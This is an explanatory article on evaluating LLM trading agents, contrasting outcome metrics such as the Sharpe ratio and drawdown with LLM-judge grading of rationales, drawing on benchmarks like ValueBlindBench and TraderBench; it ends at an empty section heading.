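# Scoring AI agents on realized outcomes such as the Sharpe ratio, compared with grading the plausibility of their text

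## Three ways to score an agent: its text, a known answer, its results

An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly gives a large language model (LLM) information and carries out the actions the model chooses. The model only produces text, and the program turns some of it into actions such as placing an order with a stockbroker, changing a price in an online shop, or entering a probability on a forecasting site. An evaluator can judge the agent by its text or by the results of its actions, and the two judgments may differ. For example, an agent can lose money on a purchase that it explained in well-informed prose, or make money on one that it explained poorly.

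Trading is a convenient place to study the disagreement because prices are public, every decision has a result in dollars, and investors have long had ways to measure such results. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 works on trading agents, of which 80 let a system choose trades and tracked the results in a simulated or live market.

### One cycle of a trading agent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replays stretches of US stock-market history to agents that start with $100,000 and may hold the stocks of at most 10 of 56 large companies. After the close of every fifth trading day, the program assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt first describes the state of the market, including the trend of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. It then lists the portfolio's cash and each holding's weight, gain or loss,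 and days since purchase. The longest part gives each of the 56 stocks' recent returns, trading volume, distance from the year's high, and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours.

The model replies with a list of orders, each with a short reason. It can buy a stock up to some share of the portfolio, sell a fraction of a holding, or move a holding to a target weight. An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged. The orders go through at the next day's opening price, minus costs of 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), a tenth of the overnight price change, and an allowance for order size. Five trading days later, the program writes a new prompt with the updated portfolio, and the cycle repeats. One pass through the whole period is a run.

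*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has the agent trade every day. The agent scans 20 stocks, picks some for a closer look at figures such as the price-to-earnings ratio, and decides for each stock whether to increase, decrease or hold. If the orders cost more than the agent has, the program sends them back for revision. The prompt in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese stocks, requires an executable decision, "not an analytical report", together with a confidence between 0 and 1 and an overall reason of at least 20 characters, which is the length of "Strong earnings, buy".

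The reason, long or short, is the agent's rationale: its explanation for a decision, which may or may not be what produced the decision.

### One decision scored three ways

Suppose that after Friday's close an agent puts a tenth of its $100,000 into a retailer. Its rationale is that quarterly profit beat analysts' estimates and that the share price stands above its 50-day average. On Monday the order fills at $50 a share, which makes 200 shares. (The retailer and its prices are invented.)

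In text grading, an experienced investor or a second language model reads the agent's rationale and grades how sound it appears. The model, called an LLM judge, usually works from a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer contains. Text grading needs nothing from the market, so the grade can be ready seconds after the agent replies, well before the market opens on Monday. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tests agents on live prices, uses a related method. A second LLM reads each day's reasoning and labels whether it refers to the portfolio's holdings, past prices or news, but does not grade it.

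A reference check compares an answer with a known correct one. No answer key lists the right stocks to buy on that Friday, so the purchase as a whole can't be checked this way. Parts of it can, such as whether profit beat the estimates and whether the 50-day average and the conversion of $10,000 into 200 shares were calculated correctly. Compiling the key takes work, but grading against it is immediate. According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier finance benchmarks for LLM agents consisted of question-and-answer tasks, which test what a model knows about finance but not how it behaves over months of trading.

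Outcome scoring measures the results of an agent's decision, regardless of its rationale. Wang scores a purchase by the stock's return minus SPY's over the next 1, 5 and 20 trading days, starting from the opening price at which the order filled. If the retailer's shares have risen 3% to $51.50 after five days and SPY has gained 1%, the purchase scores plus 2 percentage points. An agent that sold the stock that Monday would score minus 2.

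Scoring an agent by its results requires a record of prices and a choice of horizon. The horizon can matter a good deal, because after 20 days the shares may be back at $48. With live prices, a five-day score takes five trading days, but in a replay of history the later prices are already on file. Forecasts can be scored the same way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) collects questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as who will win a basketball championship. Each model gives a probability and a short rationale. The paper records both but scores only the probability, after the event has resolved.

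The decision to buy the retailer could get a high grade for its text, pass every fact check, and still lose money. One such loss would be very weak evidence of the agent's ability, because shares move for reasons that nobody could have known on the Friday. So people who score outcomes pool many decisions or follow a whole portfolio for months.

### How investors measure a result

A portfolio's return is the change in its value divided by its starting value. An investor can earn interest without skill and at practically no risk by holding Treasury bills, which are short loans to the US government. The excess return is the portfolio's return minus that interest. If a portfolio gains 1.4% in a month in which Treasury bills pay 0.4%, its excess return is 1%.

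Excess return alone favours whoever takes the largest gambles in a lucky period. The usual correction is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average excess return by the standard deviation of the excess returns, a measure of how much they vary. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, traces it to William Sharpe, who introduced it in 1966 as the "reward-to-variability ratio". He meant it for expected returns, to judge an investment in advance. Users later applied it to returns already earned, and this historical version is used to score agents. O'Connor, in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, suggests that the ratio owes much of its popularity to combining two statistics that investors already knew and cared about.

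The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take four months with excess returns of 2, -1, 3 and 0 percent.

- They sum to 4, so the average is 1% a month.
- The distances from the average are 1, -2, 2 and -1. Their squares are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 10.
- Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of months, as is standard for a sample) gives 3.33, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 1.83%.
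- The Sharpe ratio is 1 / 1.83 = 0.55 a month.

Investors usually state the ratio per year. The average return over twelve months is twelve times the monthly average, but the standard deviation is only the square root of twelve times the monthly figure, because good and bad months partly cancel. This assumes that one month's return does not influence the next. The annual ratio is therefore the monthly ratio multiplied by the square root of twelve, about 3.46, which gives 1.90. Kidd reports that Sharpe recommended measuring over short periods such as months and then annualizing. Longer measuring periods tend to show lower volatility, so a manager can inflate the ratio by choosing them.

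A Sharpe ratio of 1.90 would be very good, but four months of returns are too few to establish it. A fifth month of -4% would bring the average return, and therefore the ratio, to zero. Even a year of daily returns leaves the ratio very uncertain. Among the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang started from, the median width of the 95% interval around a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9. An interval that wide centred on 1.90 would run from just below zero to almost 4.

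The Sharpe ratio also doesn't depend on the order of returns. Shuffling the four months leaves it at 0.55. The order matters to an investor because several bad months in a row may force a sale, which is why researchers also report the drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from an earlier peak. A portfolio that climbs from $100,000 to $110,000 and then drops to $99,000 has lost 1% since the start but has a drawdown of 10%. The maximum drawdown is the deepest such fall in the period. In Chen and colleagues' four-month test, a portfolio that held 20 stocks in equal parts throughout gained 0.4% overall but had a maximum drawdown of 15.2%. Chen and colleagues also compute the Sortino ratio, a variant of the Sharpe ratio that counts only downward swings as risk.

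Exposure and alpha are used to separate the effect of an agent's choices from the effect of the market it traded in. Exposure, or beta, is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market or with a common style such as growth stocks, which are shares of companies that investors expect to grow quickly. A portfolio with a market beta of 0.5 tends to fall 5% when the market falls 10%. An investor can get that beta without judging any company by putting half the money in an index fund and half in Treasury bills. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the exposures earned. If the market's excess return is 12% and a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 has an excess return of 9%, exposure accounts for 6 percentage points and alpha for 3.

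In practice there are several exposures to subtract. Wang estimates exposures to four factors by regression, which fits the portfolio's daily excess returns to the factors' daily returns. The factors are the market, small companies relative to large ones, growth stocks relative to the market, and recent winners relative to recent losers. The Sharpe ratio doesn't subtract these exposures. It compares every portfolio with the same riskless asset, so an index fund can have a high Sharpe ratio in a good year for shares.

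### Replay, pretend money, real money

Researchers use "realized" for results that differ greatly in how close they are to actual trading. The furthest from it is the backtest, in which the agent trades on past market data as if it were living through the period. Chen and colleagues replay 82 trading days from March to June 2025, and Wang replays most of 2026 and all of 2022 and 2020. A backtest is cheap to run, and a model released next year can trade exactly the same days. But no money changes hands, and the designer has to supply what a market would have, above all the price at which an order fills. The designer also has to keep the agent from using information from later dates, which is hard. American regulators treat such figures cautiously. As the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) explains, the marketing rule for registered investment advisers classes backtests as "hypothetical performance",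 meaning results that no portfolio of the adviser actually achieved.

In a live test, the agent trades on prices as they arrive, so no information about later prices can leak to it. But live tests take time and cannot be repeated. As Wang points out, nobody can rerun the 50 trading days of *LiveTradeBench* for a newer model.

Most live tests could use either pretend money (paper trading) or real money, and Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about the difference in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. From June to August 2026, they followed agents that users had set up to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. The agents traded mostly on paper accounts of $10,000. The prices were live, but the simulated trading was more forgiving than real trading. Every paper order was filled at the current price with no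 slippage, the gap between the price a trader sees and the price the trader gets. No account paid funding, the regular payments between holders of opposite positions. The simulator also closed failing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, which gave some of them time to recover that they would not have had in a real account.

Trading with real money removes these advantages. Earlier in 2026 the same group ran 3,505 accounts in which agents traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days, at a fee of 2.3% on every swap. At that rate, a token has to rise about 4.8% for a trader to break even after buying and selling it. A large real order also moves the price against the trader, an effect that a simulator can only estimate. But real-money samples can be small. The real-money part of Barton and colleagues' later fleet came from 6 users, with positions between $14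 and $2,000. A long backtest may therefore provide more evidence than a small real account, though of a weaker kind.

### What speaks for results, and what speaks for reading

People who give money to a trading agent want more money at a risk they can bear, and outcome scoring measures that directly. Any other grade is a proxy. Good prose is worth rewarding here only so far as it accompanies good results, and checking that requires measuring the results. Outcome scoring also needs no judge. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same prices gets the same Sharpe ratio, whereas two judges using the same rubric may well disagree. This is one reason *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2026) scores simulated trading purely on performance. Finally, fluent writing cannot raise the score. A language model trained on a vast amount of financial commentary can imitate it on any subject, but its writing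 doesn't change the closing price. The same advantages apply wherever an agent's work has a countable result, such as a shop's sales or a forecast that comes true.

Someone grading an agent's text can stop an order based on a misread headline before it reaches the market, whereas a result arrives only after money is at stake. The grader can also learn more from the text of a single decision than from a single return. The text may also contain evidence of how the agent decided. Two agents might both buy the same retailer's stock and gain 2 points, one because it understood the earnings report and the other because it confused the company with another of the same name. They would receive identical outcome scores, even though only the first deserves to be trusted with the next decision.

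That last advantage depends on the rationale being a true account of the decision. Xia and colleagues treat this as an engineering problem still to be solved in each system, one that calls for structured logs of what the agent received and what it did. The layout of a reply can already give grounds for doubt. In the format that Wang prescribes, the reason comes last in each order, so a model that follows it has written "buy" before it writes why. (A model that reasons privately before it answers may have settled both earlier.)

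## How text is graded and what the graders reward

An LLM judge gives a numerical score to what an agent wrote. For example, in *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had four LLM agents trade cryptocurrency and three LLM judges grade the agents' rationales, then tested whether anyone should rely on the grades.

### From rationale to grade

For each decision, the agent received an hour of minute-by-minute prices, the state of its portfolio, and constraints such as a cap on leverage (trading with borrowed money). It replied with a few trades and a free-text rationale. Chang and colleagues removed dates and events from the input so the models could not recognize the period.

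1. The researchers wrote a rubric with six dimensions: action coherence, risk alignment, uncertainty handling, position sizing, information use and constraint awareness. Short descriptions called anchors told the judge what earns each grade from 1 to 5.
2. A judge read the rationale with the rubric and returned a score for every dimension. The six scores counted equally towards its grade.
3. Models from three companies served as judges. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each rationale once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. The researchers averaged Claude's three scores first, so that Claude would not count triple.
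4. The average over the three judges was the final grade.

Five calls for each of 1,100 rationales make 5,500 calls.

A judge can also compare two answers instead of scoring one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) print a typical prompt, in which the model must act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and then picks A or B. Comparisons are convenient for ranking agents, but deciding whether to let a single trade through requires a score.

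### Measuring agreement between judges

A grade that depends on which model happened to give it is of little use, so evaluators check whether judges agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what luck would produce. Suppose two judges grade four rationales (the grades are invented):

| Rationale | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
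| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The judges give the same grade to two of the four rationales, which is 50% agreement. Some grades would match even if each judge assigned its grades at random. Judge 1 gives a 5 half of the time and judge 2 a quarter of the time, so both would give a 5 to the same rationale by chance one time in eight. The chance of both giving a 4 is also one in eight, and the judges have no other grade in common, so chance agreement is 25%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.50 - 0.25) / (1 - 0.25) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

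Plain kappa counts a 5 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account, and the version that Chang and colleagues use squares it. The squared differences in the table average 0.5. The average expected by chance is 2, which comes from pairing every grade from judge 1 with every grade from judge 2 and averaging the squared differences of these 16 pairs. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 - 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. The same eight grades give a raw agreement of 50%, a plain kappa of 0.33 and a weighted kappa of 0.75, so a reader who compares two benchmarks has to know which statistic each one uses.

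Correcting for chance can lower a judge's score substantially. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, partly on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 66% of the time, when random guessing would be right about half the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28.

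High agreement doesn't make a verdict right, either. Norman and colleagues also ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.99 for repeating its own verdicts, where 1 is perfect, but the share of wins for the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from an even 50%, so it was repeating the same bias. Several judges that share a bias would likewise agree with each other on wrong verdicts.

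### Order, length and a familiar style

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues popularized LLM judges with MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. They also described the judges' main faults, which Lukassen and colleagues summarize as favouring answers for their position, for their length, and for being the judge's own. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found different results for each bias.

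The order of items in a prompt now affects most strong models much less. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers being judged and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The net change was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o (2024), and between 1 and 6 for five judges from 2026. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar improvement on multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, where order had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

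There are exceptions. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no such preference. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no order bias on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' audit, but its bias was among the most visible in *Tampered ML* (2026), where the judge must tell a sound machine-learning study from a version with a planted flaw. Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound study in one order and the flawed one when the order was reversed. In those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was usually able to find the flaw.

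The common remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. A conflict also suggests that the judge is unreliable on that pair. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the known correct verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the others, which is about chance. Presentation order is not an issue when a judge scores one rationale at a time, as the judges of Chang and colleagues did.

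Length is harder to assess because a longer answer may also be a better one. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. On a scale from -1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to 1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 -0.12. Newer judges seem to penalize padding. When Lukassen and colleagues added redundant phrases to the better of two answers, the five judges from 2026 changed 10% to 19% of their verdicts, mostly against the padded answer.

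Yet longer answers still get better grades in ordinary use. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then grade and rank all the answers. Answers twice as long scored an average of 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote them. The results are compatible if current judges mark down filler but reward coverage, the number of relevant points in an answer. Completeness was one of the five grading criteria, so longer answers may have deserved some of that gain.

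The same experiment measured how far models prefer their own answers. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer. This helps separate bias from quality, since a strong model's answer may deserve to win. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places out of eight on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowing which model had written which answer. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, and removing the rubric barely changed it. The most likely explanation is that a judge responds to features it shares with the writer, such as style, formatting or a preferred kind of evidence. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whose rankings are closer to those of experts.

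*Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. A model that grades several trading agents may therefore favour the agent built on it, and hiding the agents' names won't prevent this.

Other features of presentation now sway judges more than order does. Soumik gave judges the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, with headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. Tone has a large effect as well. When Lukassen and colleagues used answers from an earlier benchmark that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100, nearly always against the rewritten answer. An invented citation attached to the better answer also counted against it. (Some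 rewrites may have made the answers less clear, and distrust of an implausible citation may be sound judgment.)

Judges do better at spotting broken reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues tested them on answers that had the right final result but a nonsensical argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react in 35 of 100 cases, beyond chance, and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10. But the nonsense was blatant. One answer, about the price of a magazine, divided by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. An investment rationale can go wrong much less visibly, for instance by treating a one-time sale of property as growth in profit.

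### Human graders are swayed too

Human graders share some of these weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, which found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges. A fake reference makes a claim look better supported than it is, so it can raise a wrong answer's score even when a person is grading.

Presentation may sway people less than it sways LLM judges. Soumik asked two human annotators to compare 30 of the pairs with identical content. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues mention a 2023 finding that LLM judges prefer longer answers more than people do. These experiments isolate single features of presentation and do not measure how often an experienced investor would approve a well-argued case for a bad trade.

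Evaluators can combine human and model graders. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026), Tian, Yu and colleagues at a Chinese financial-data company graded three agents on 62 research tasks. They checked figures against explicit rules or reference values. Two LLM judges graded the quality of the analysis, and human experts reviewed large disagreements. The expert review lowered the overall scores of all three agents. The LLM judges could have been too generous, but the experts also dealt with faults in the evaluation itself, such as missing evidence.

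### What the ValueBlindBench judges rewarded

ValueBlindBench contains 1,000 honest decisions, 250 from each of four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Chang and colleagues added 100 planted rationales, half of them long, confident and wrong, and half short but correct. The short ones had at most 60 tokens (roughly, words), cited at least three features of the market, and did not hedge. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before scoring. They also decided to publish a ranking if weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged at least 0.4 over the three pairs of judges. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they would report only a finding about the method, and below 0.2 they would stop.

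Overall agreement was 0.72, well above the threshold. On individual dimensions it ranged from 0.94 for action coherence to 0.20 for constraint awareness, and the second-lowest score was 0.60 for information use. Constraint awareness covers whether the agent respected its limits on cash, position size and leverage, which is among the first things a risk manager would want to know. A reader who saw only the overall figure would have assumed that the judges agreed on this dimension too.

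| Rationales | Number | Average grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 4.35 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 50 | 1.44 |
| Short and correct | 50 | 1.54 |

The judges gave the wrong rationales low grades even though they were long and confident, which is evidence against the suspicion that LLM judges simply reward fluent prose. But the correct rationales, which were brief, scored only 0.10 points above the wrong ones and 2.81 points below the honest ones. Someone who sees a grade of 1.5 therefore cannot tell whether the agent misjudged the market or just wrote too little.

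Chang and colleagues attribute the low grades to the judges severely penalizing any rationale shorter than about 60 tokens, whatever its substance. Their own data make that doubtful. Of Gemini's honest rationales, 84% were shorter than 60 tokens, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's and none of Qwen's. If shortness alone lowered a grade by 2.81 points, Gemini's average would have been more than 2 points below the other two, but all three averages were within 0.03 points of each other.

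Something else about the planted rationales must have lowered their scores, most likely what they left out. They were designed not to hedge, but one of the six dimensions grades the handling of uncertainty. A text that names three features of the market may also omit position size and constraints. Chang and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish a preference for fuller writing from a preference for rationales that cover every point of the rubric. The second preference would be the same reward for coverage that appears in the medical grades. An agent can get that reward by mentioning every dimension, without making a better trade.

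The ranking of the agents was only partly stable. Claude came first with each of the three judges, and it stayed first when the researchers removed Claude from the panel, so a preference for its own style doesn't explain the result. The judges disagreed about the other three places. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means the same order, and between single judges it ran from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers then asked a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to compare Qwen with Gemini. It found a gap of 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They declared the three agents tied. With a single judge they could have published a complete ranking, and a different choice of judge would have changed it. (Judges also spread widely in *TraderBench*, the benchmark that keeps them out of its trading scores.)

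Scores for constraint awareness depended on how the rubric was worded. An anchor such as "considers constraints" leaves much to the judge's discretion. The researchers rewrote the anchors for this dimension alone so that, to earn the top grade, an agent had to state its cash, subtract the cost of the trade, and compare the resulting position and leverage with their caps. When GPT-5.5 regraded 120 rationales, the average score on this dimension fell by 0.42 points, the scores spread further apart, and Qwen replaced Claude in first place. Claude had apparently gained under the vague wording because the judge could accept a long discussion of constraints in place of a calculation. Only one judge did the regrading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new wording would make judges agree.

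With numeric anchors, a program can also check part of the text against a reference instead of leaving it to a text grader. For example, it can verify that cash minus cost equals the stated remainder, and it will do so the same way every time.

### Why grade before the returns are in

Chang and colleagues grade text because some decisions have to be made before trading results are informative. A developer, for example, has to choose which version of an agent to release and which of its rationales to use for further training. An investment thesis can look wrong for two quarters and turn out right over five years, and a trade that pays off within the hour may be entirely due to luck. They estimate that the noise in returns over periods shorter than several years is about as large as the signal. They still consider returns the final test, but someone who always waits for them will make many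 decisions without evidence.

Chang and colleagues argue that experienced investors are not a source of truth for grading either. They regard a human panel as one more measuring instrument, to which evaluators should apply the same tests of agreement and planted controls. An investment committee doesn't know the outcome any more than a model does, and its members may disagree, reward a polished memo, or mark down a terse one that is correct.

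This argument is persuasive, but it applies equally to the LLM panel. If neither human experts nor LLM judges have access to the truth, agreement within either group shows that its members share a standard, not that the standard is correct. Comparing the two groups would still have been informative. For example, if experts had recognized the short rationales as correct, the fault would clearly have been with the judges or their rubric. ValueBlindBench has no human panel, and all three of its judges were also among the agents under test.

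The experiment also differs from the problem that motivates it. The agents traded only cryptocurrency, on minute-by-minute prices, and never read a company's accounts or defended a thesis over years. They may have written their rationales to fit trades they had already chosen, so a high grade from the judges does not prove that the decision process was sound. The reason for grading text is the long wait for returns, but a backtest like this one involves hardly any wait. A single hour's return would reveal little, but the researchers could have checked across 1,000 decisions whether trades with better grades tended to earn more. They did not report such a comparison.

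## What trading results expose that text grades miss

In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues published TraderBench, which scores twelve models on both written finance questions and trading, so each model's text grades can be compared with its trading results. The researchers conclude that evaluators should prefer measured performance to LLM judges wherever possible.

### Four kinds of task, one scored on returns

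Each model runs in the same agent program with the same six tools, which fetch company filings and market data, run Python code, price options, simulate trades and calculate risk. In the published run, 42 tasks counted towards the score, divided into four equally weighted sections.

| Section | Tasks | What the agent does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | 18 | Finds figures in filings and market data and reasons from them | Exact match with a known answer, or an LLM judge with a rubric |
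| Analytical reasoning | 9 | Solves self-contained problems such as pricing a bond | LLM judge: method 30%, calculation 30%, final answer 40% |
| Options | 9 | Builds an option strategy and calculates its profits and risks | Four part-scores of equal weight |
| Crypto trading | 6 | Trades on past cryptocurrency prices | Formula applied to the trading results |

In the crypto section, total return makes up 35% of the score, the Sharpe ratio 30%, the win rate (how often the agent comes out ahead) 20% and the maximum drawdown 15%. The agent faces four versions of the price history:

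- The baseline version has the real prices and counts for 40%.
- The noisy version adds random errors to the prices, with a standard deviation of 2%, and occasional jumps in trading volume to three times the normal level. It counts for 30%.
- The "meta" version combines noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which the price crosses a level that traders watch and then turns back. It counts for 10%.
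- The adversarial version contains false signals aimed at popular trading rules. One such rule is to buy when the average price of recent days rises above the average of a longer period, so the altered prices produce misleading crossings. It counts for 20%.

### One set of answers, three judges

Yuan and colleagues then took the answers that GPT-5.2 had given and had three models score them.

| Judge | Retrieval | Reasoning | Options | Crypto |
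|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 |
| Range | 28.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 |

On retrieval, one judge gave a set of answers 78 points and another gave the same answers 49, even though some retrieval tasks have exact answers that leave a judge no discretion. The overall score differed by 11.3 points depending on the judge. The top three models on the leaderboard are only 2.4 points apart, so another judge might have changed their order, or it might have lowered every score equally and kept the order the same. Only one model was rescored, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

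The crypto score hardly changed. A formula applied to the same trades should give exactly the same score, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain the 0.3-point difference. Still, the result is good evidence that the score is reliable in one respect, in that it does not depend on who does the scoring. But as with text grades, agreement does not show that the score is valid, meaning that it measures trading ability.

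The comparison also leaves out the kinds of unreliability that matter most for trading. Yuan and colleagues ran each model once, on six crypto tasks. A second run of the same model, or six other stretches of price history, might have changed the crypto score by far more than 0.3 points. Their comparison cannot detect this variation because it reuses a single set of trades. Replacing the judge with a formula removes disagreement between judges, but the score still depends on luck in the run and in the market.

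### Steady scores from agents that hardly trade

Seven of the twelve models scored between 32 and 34.3 on every version of the price data, and none of the seven varied by more than 1.7 points. The table shows the other five, with one of the seven for comparison.

| Model | Baseline | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
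| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (one of the seven) | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Yuan and colleagues suspect that the seven agents either traded very little or bought once and held. An agent that ignores price signals can't be misled by false ones, so measuring robustness by the gap between results on clean and manipulated prices would rank these agents near the top. The paper doesn't report how many orders each agent placed, which would show whether the suspicion is right.

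This behaviour does not show up in the written sections. Grok 4.1 Fast had the benchmark's best scores on retrieval (61.6) and options (72.2) and came second overall. Gemma 3 27B, which had the best crypto score, came last on retrieval and reasoning. Reading an inactive agent's rationales one at a time might not expose the problem either, since "the signals are mixed, so I will wait" is a sensible reason on any given day and becomes a fault only if the agent gives it every day.

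Four of the five active models scored higher on the adversarial prices, which were designed to mislead them, than on the real prices. Only Gemma scored lower, by 7.5 points, and it lost far more to plain random noise (28.5 points). The models may make little use of the indicators that the false signals imitate, or the signals may have been too weak. With so few tasks, a handful of lucky or unlucky trades could also explain the pattern. The section is therefore inconclusive as a test of resistance to manipulation.

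The same caution applies to the paper's result about longer reasoning. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering, its retrieval score rose from 14.4 to 40.5, while its crypto score rose by 0.3 and its options score fell by 0.1. Yuan and colleagues summarize this as zero impact on trading, but they tested only Qwen3-32B, which is one of the seven models that seem to barely trade. If it didn't trade with or without the extra reasoning, the experiment can't show whether reasoning leads to better trades.

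Two other benchmarks compare a larger Qwen3 model with and without reasoning. In the backtest by Chen and colleagues, it returned 2.5% with reasoning and 2.4% without, but its maximum drawdown was larger with reasoning (14.9% against 11.2%). In the live test *LiveTradeBench*, it gained 1.8% on US stocks with reasoning and 3.5% without. None of these results suggests that reasoning helps, but all three comparisons use Qwen models from 2025, and OpenAI's o3, a model built for reasoning, had the second-best stock return of the 21 models in the live test.

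### A well-described hedge with the wrong numbers

The option tasks exposed a different failure. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price until a set date. Its value depends on several things at once, and traders describe these dependencies with numbers called the Greeks:

- Delta is the change in the option's value when the share price rises by $1.
- Gamma is the change in delta for the same $1 rise.
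- Theta is the value the option loses with each day that passes.
- Vega is the change in its value when the volatility that traders expect rises by one percentage point.

A trader needs to know an option's delta, the change in its value for each dollar the share price moves, to control risk. In a made-up example, an agent owns options to buy 1,000 shares, with a delta of 0.6 per share, so the options gain or lose about $600 for every dollar the share price moves. To cancel that risk, the agent should borrow and sell 600 shares, a position that gains when the price falls. If it miscalculates delta as 0.4, it sells only 400, and the portfolio still gains or loses about $200 for every dollar the price moves. A $5 fall then loses it about $1,000. With either delta, the agent would describe the position in the same words, as a hedge against movements in the share price.

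Yuan and colleagues scored profit and loss calculations, strategy, the Greeks and risk management separately. On average, the twelve models scored 87 out of 100 for calculating the maximum profit, maximum loss and break-even price, and 70 for choosing and explaining a strategy. They averaged 34 for the Greeks, where an answer had to be within 5% of the correct value, and the best model scored 53. GPT-4o had the widest gap between profit and loss (88) and the Greeks (18).

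The models calculated maximum losses well but did worse on Greeks. A maximum loss usually takes a few additions and subtractions, whereas a Greek requires a pricing formula with the correct time to expiry and expected volatility. Yuan and colleagues call this a gap between concepts and computation, but the label doesn't fit well because both tasks are computations. The agents had a tool that evaluates the pricing formula, so Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models passed it the wrong inputs or misread its output.

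The paper's conclusion mistakenly lists precision on the Greeks alongside the Sharpe ratio as a "realized" metric. A program scored that precision by comparing the agent's delta with a known value, which is a reference check and not a market outcome. A reference check can catch a faulty hedge before the trade, while a return might hide the fault. If the share price in the example had risen by $5, the miscalculated hedge would have made about $1,000, and an outcome score would have rewarded the error.

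Chen and colleagues also found simpler arithmetic errors, such as agents miscalculating how many shares to trade. Agents sometimes returned orders in a format the program could not read. Models that reason at length made fewer arithmetic errors than other models but more format errors, probably because they wrote needlessly complicated replies.

### Do models that write well also trade well?

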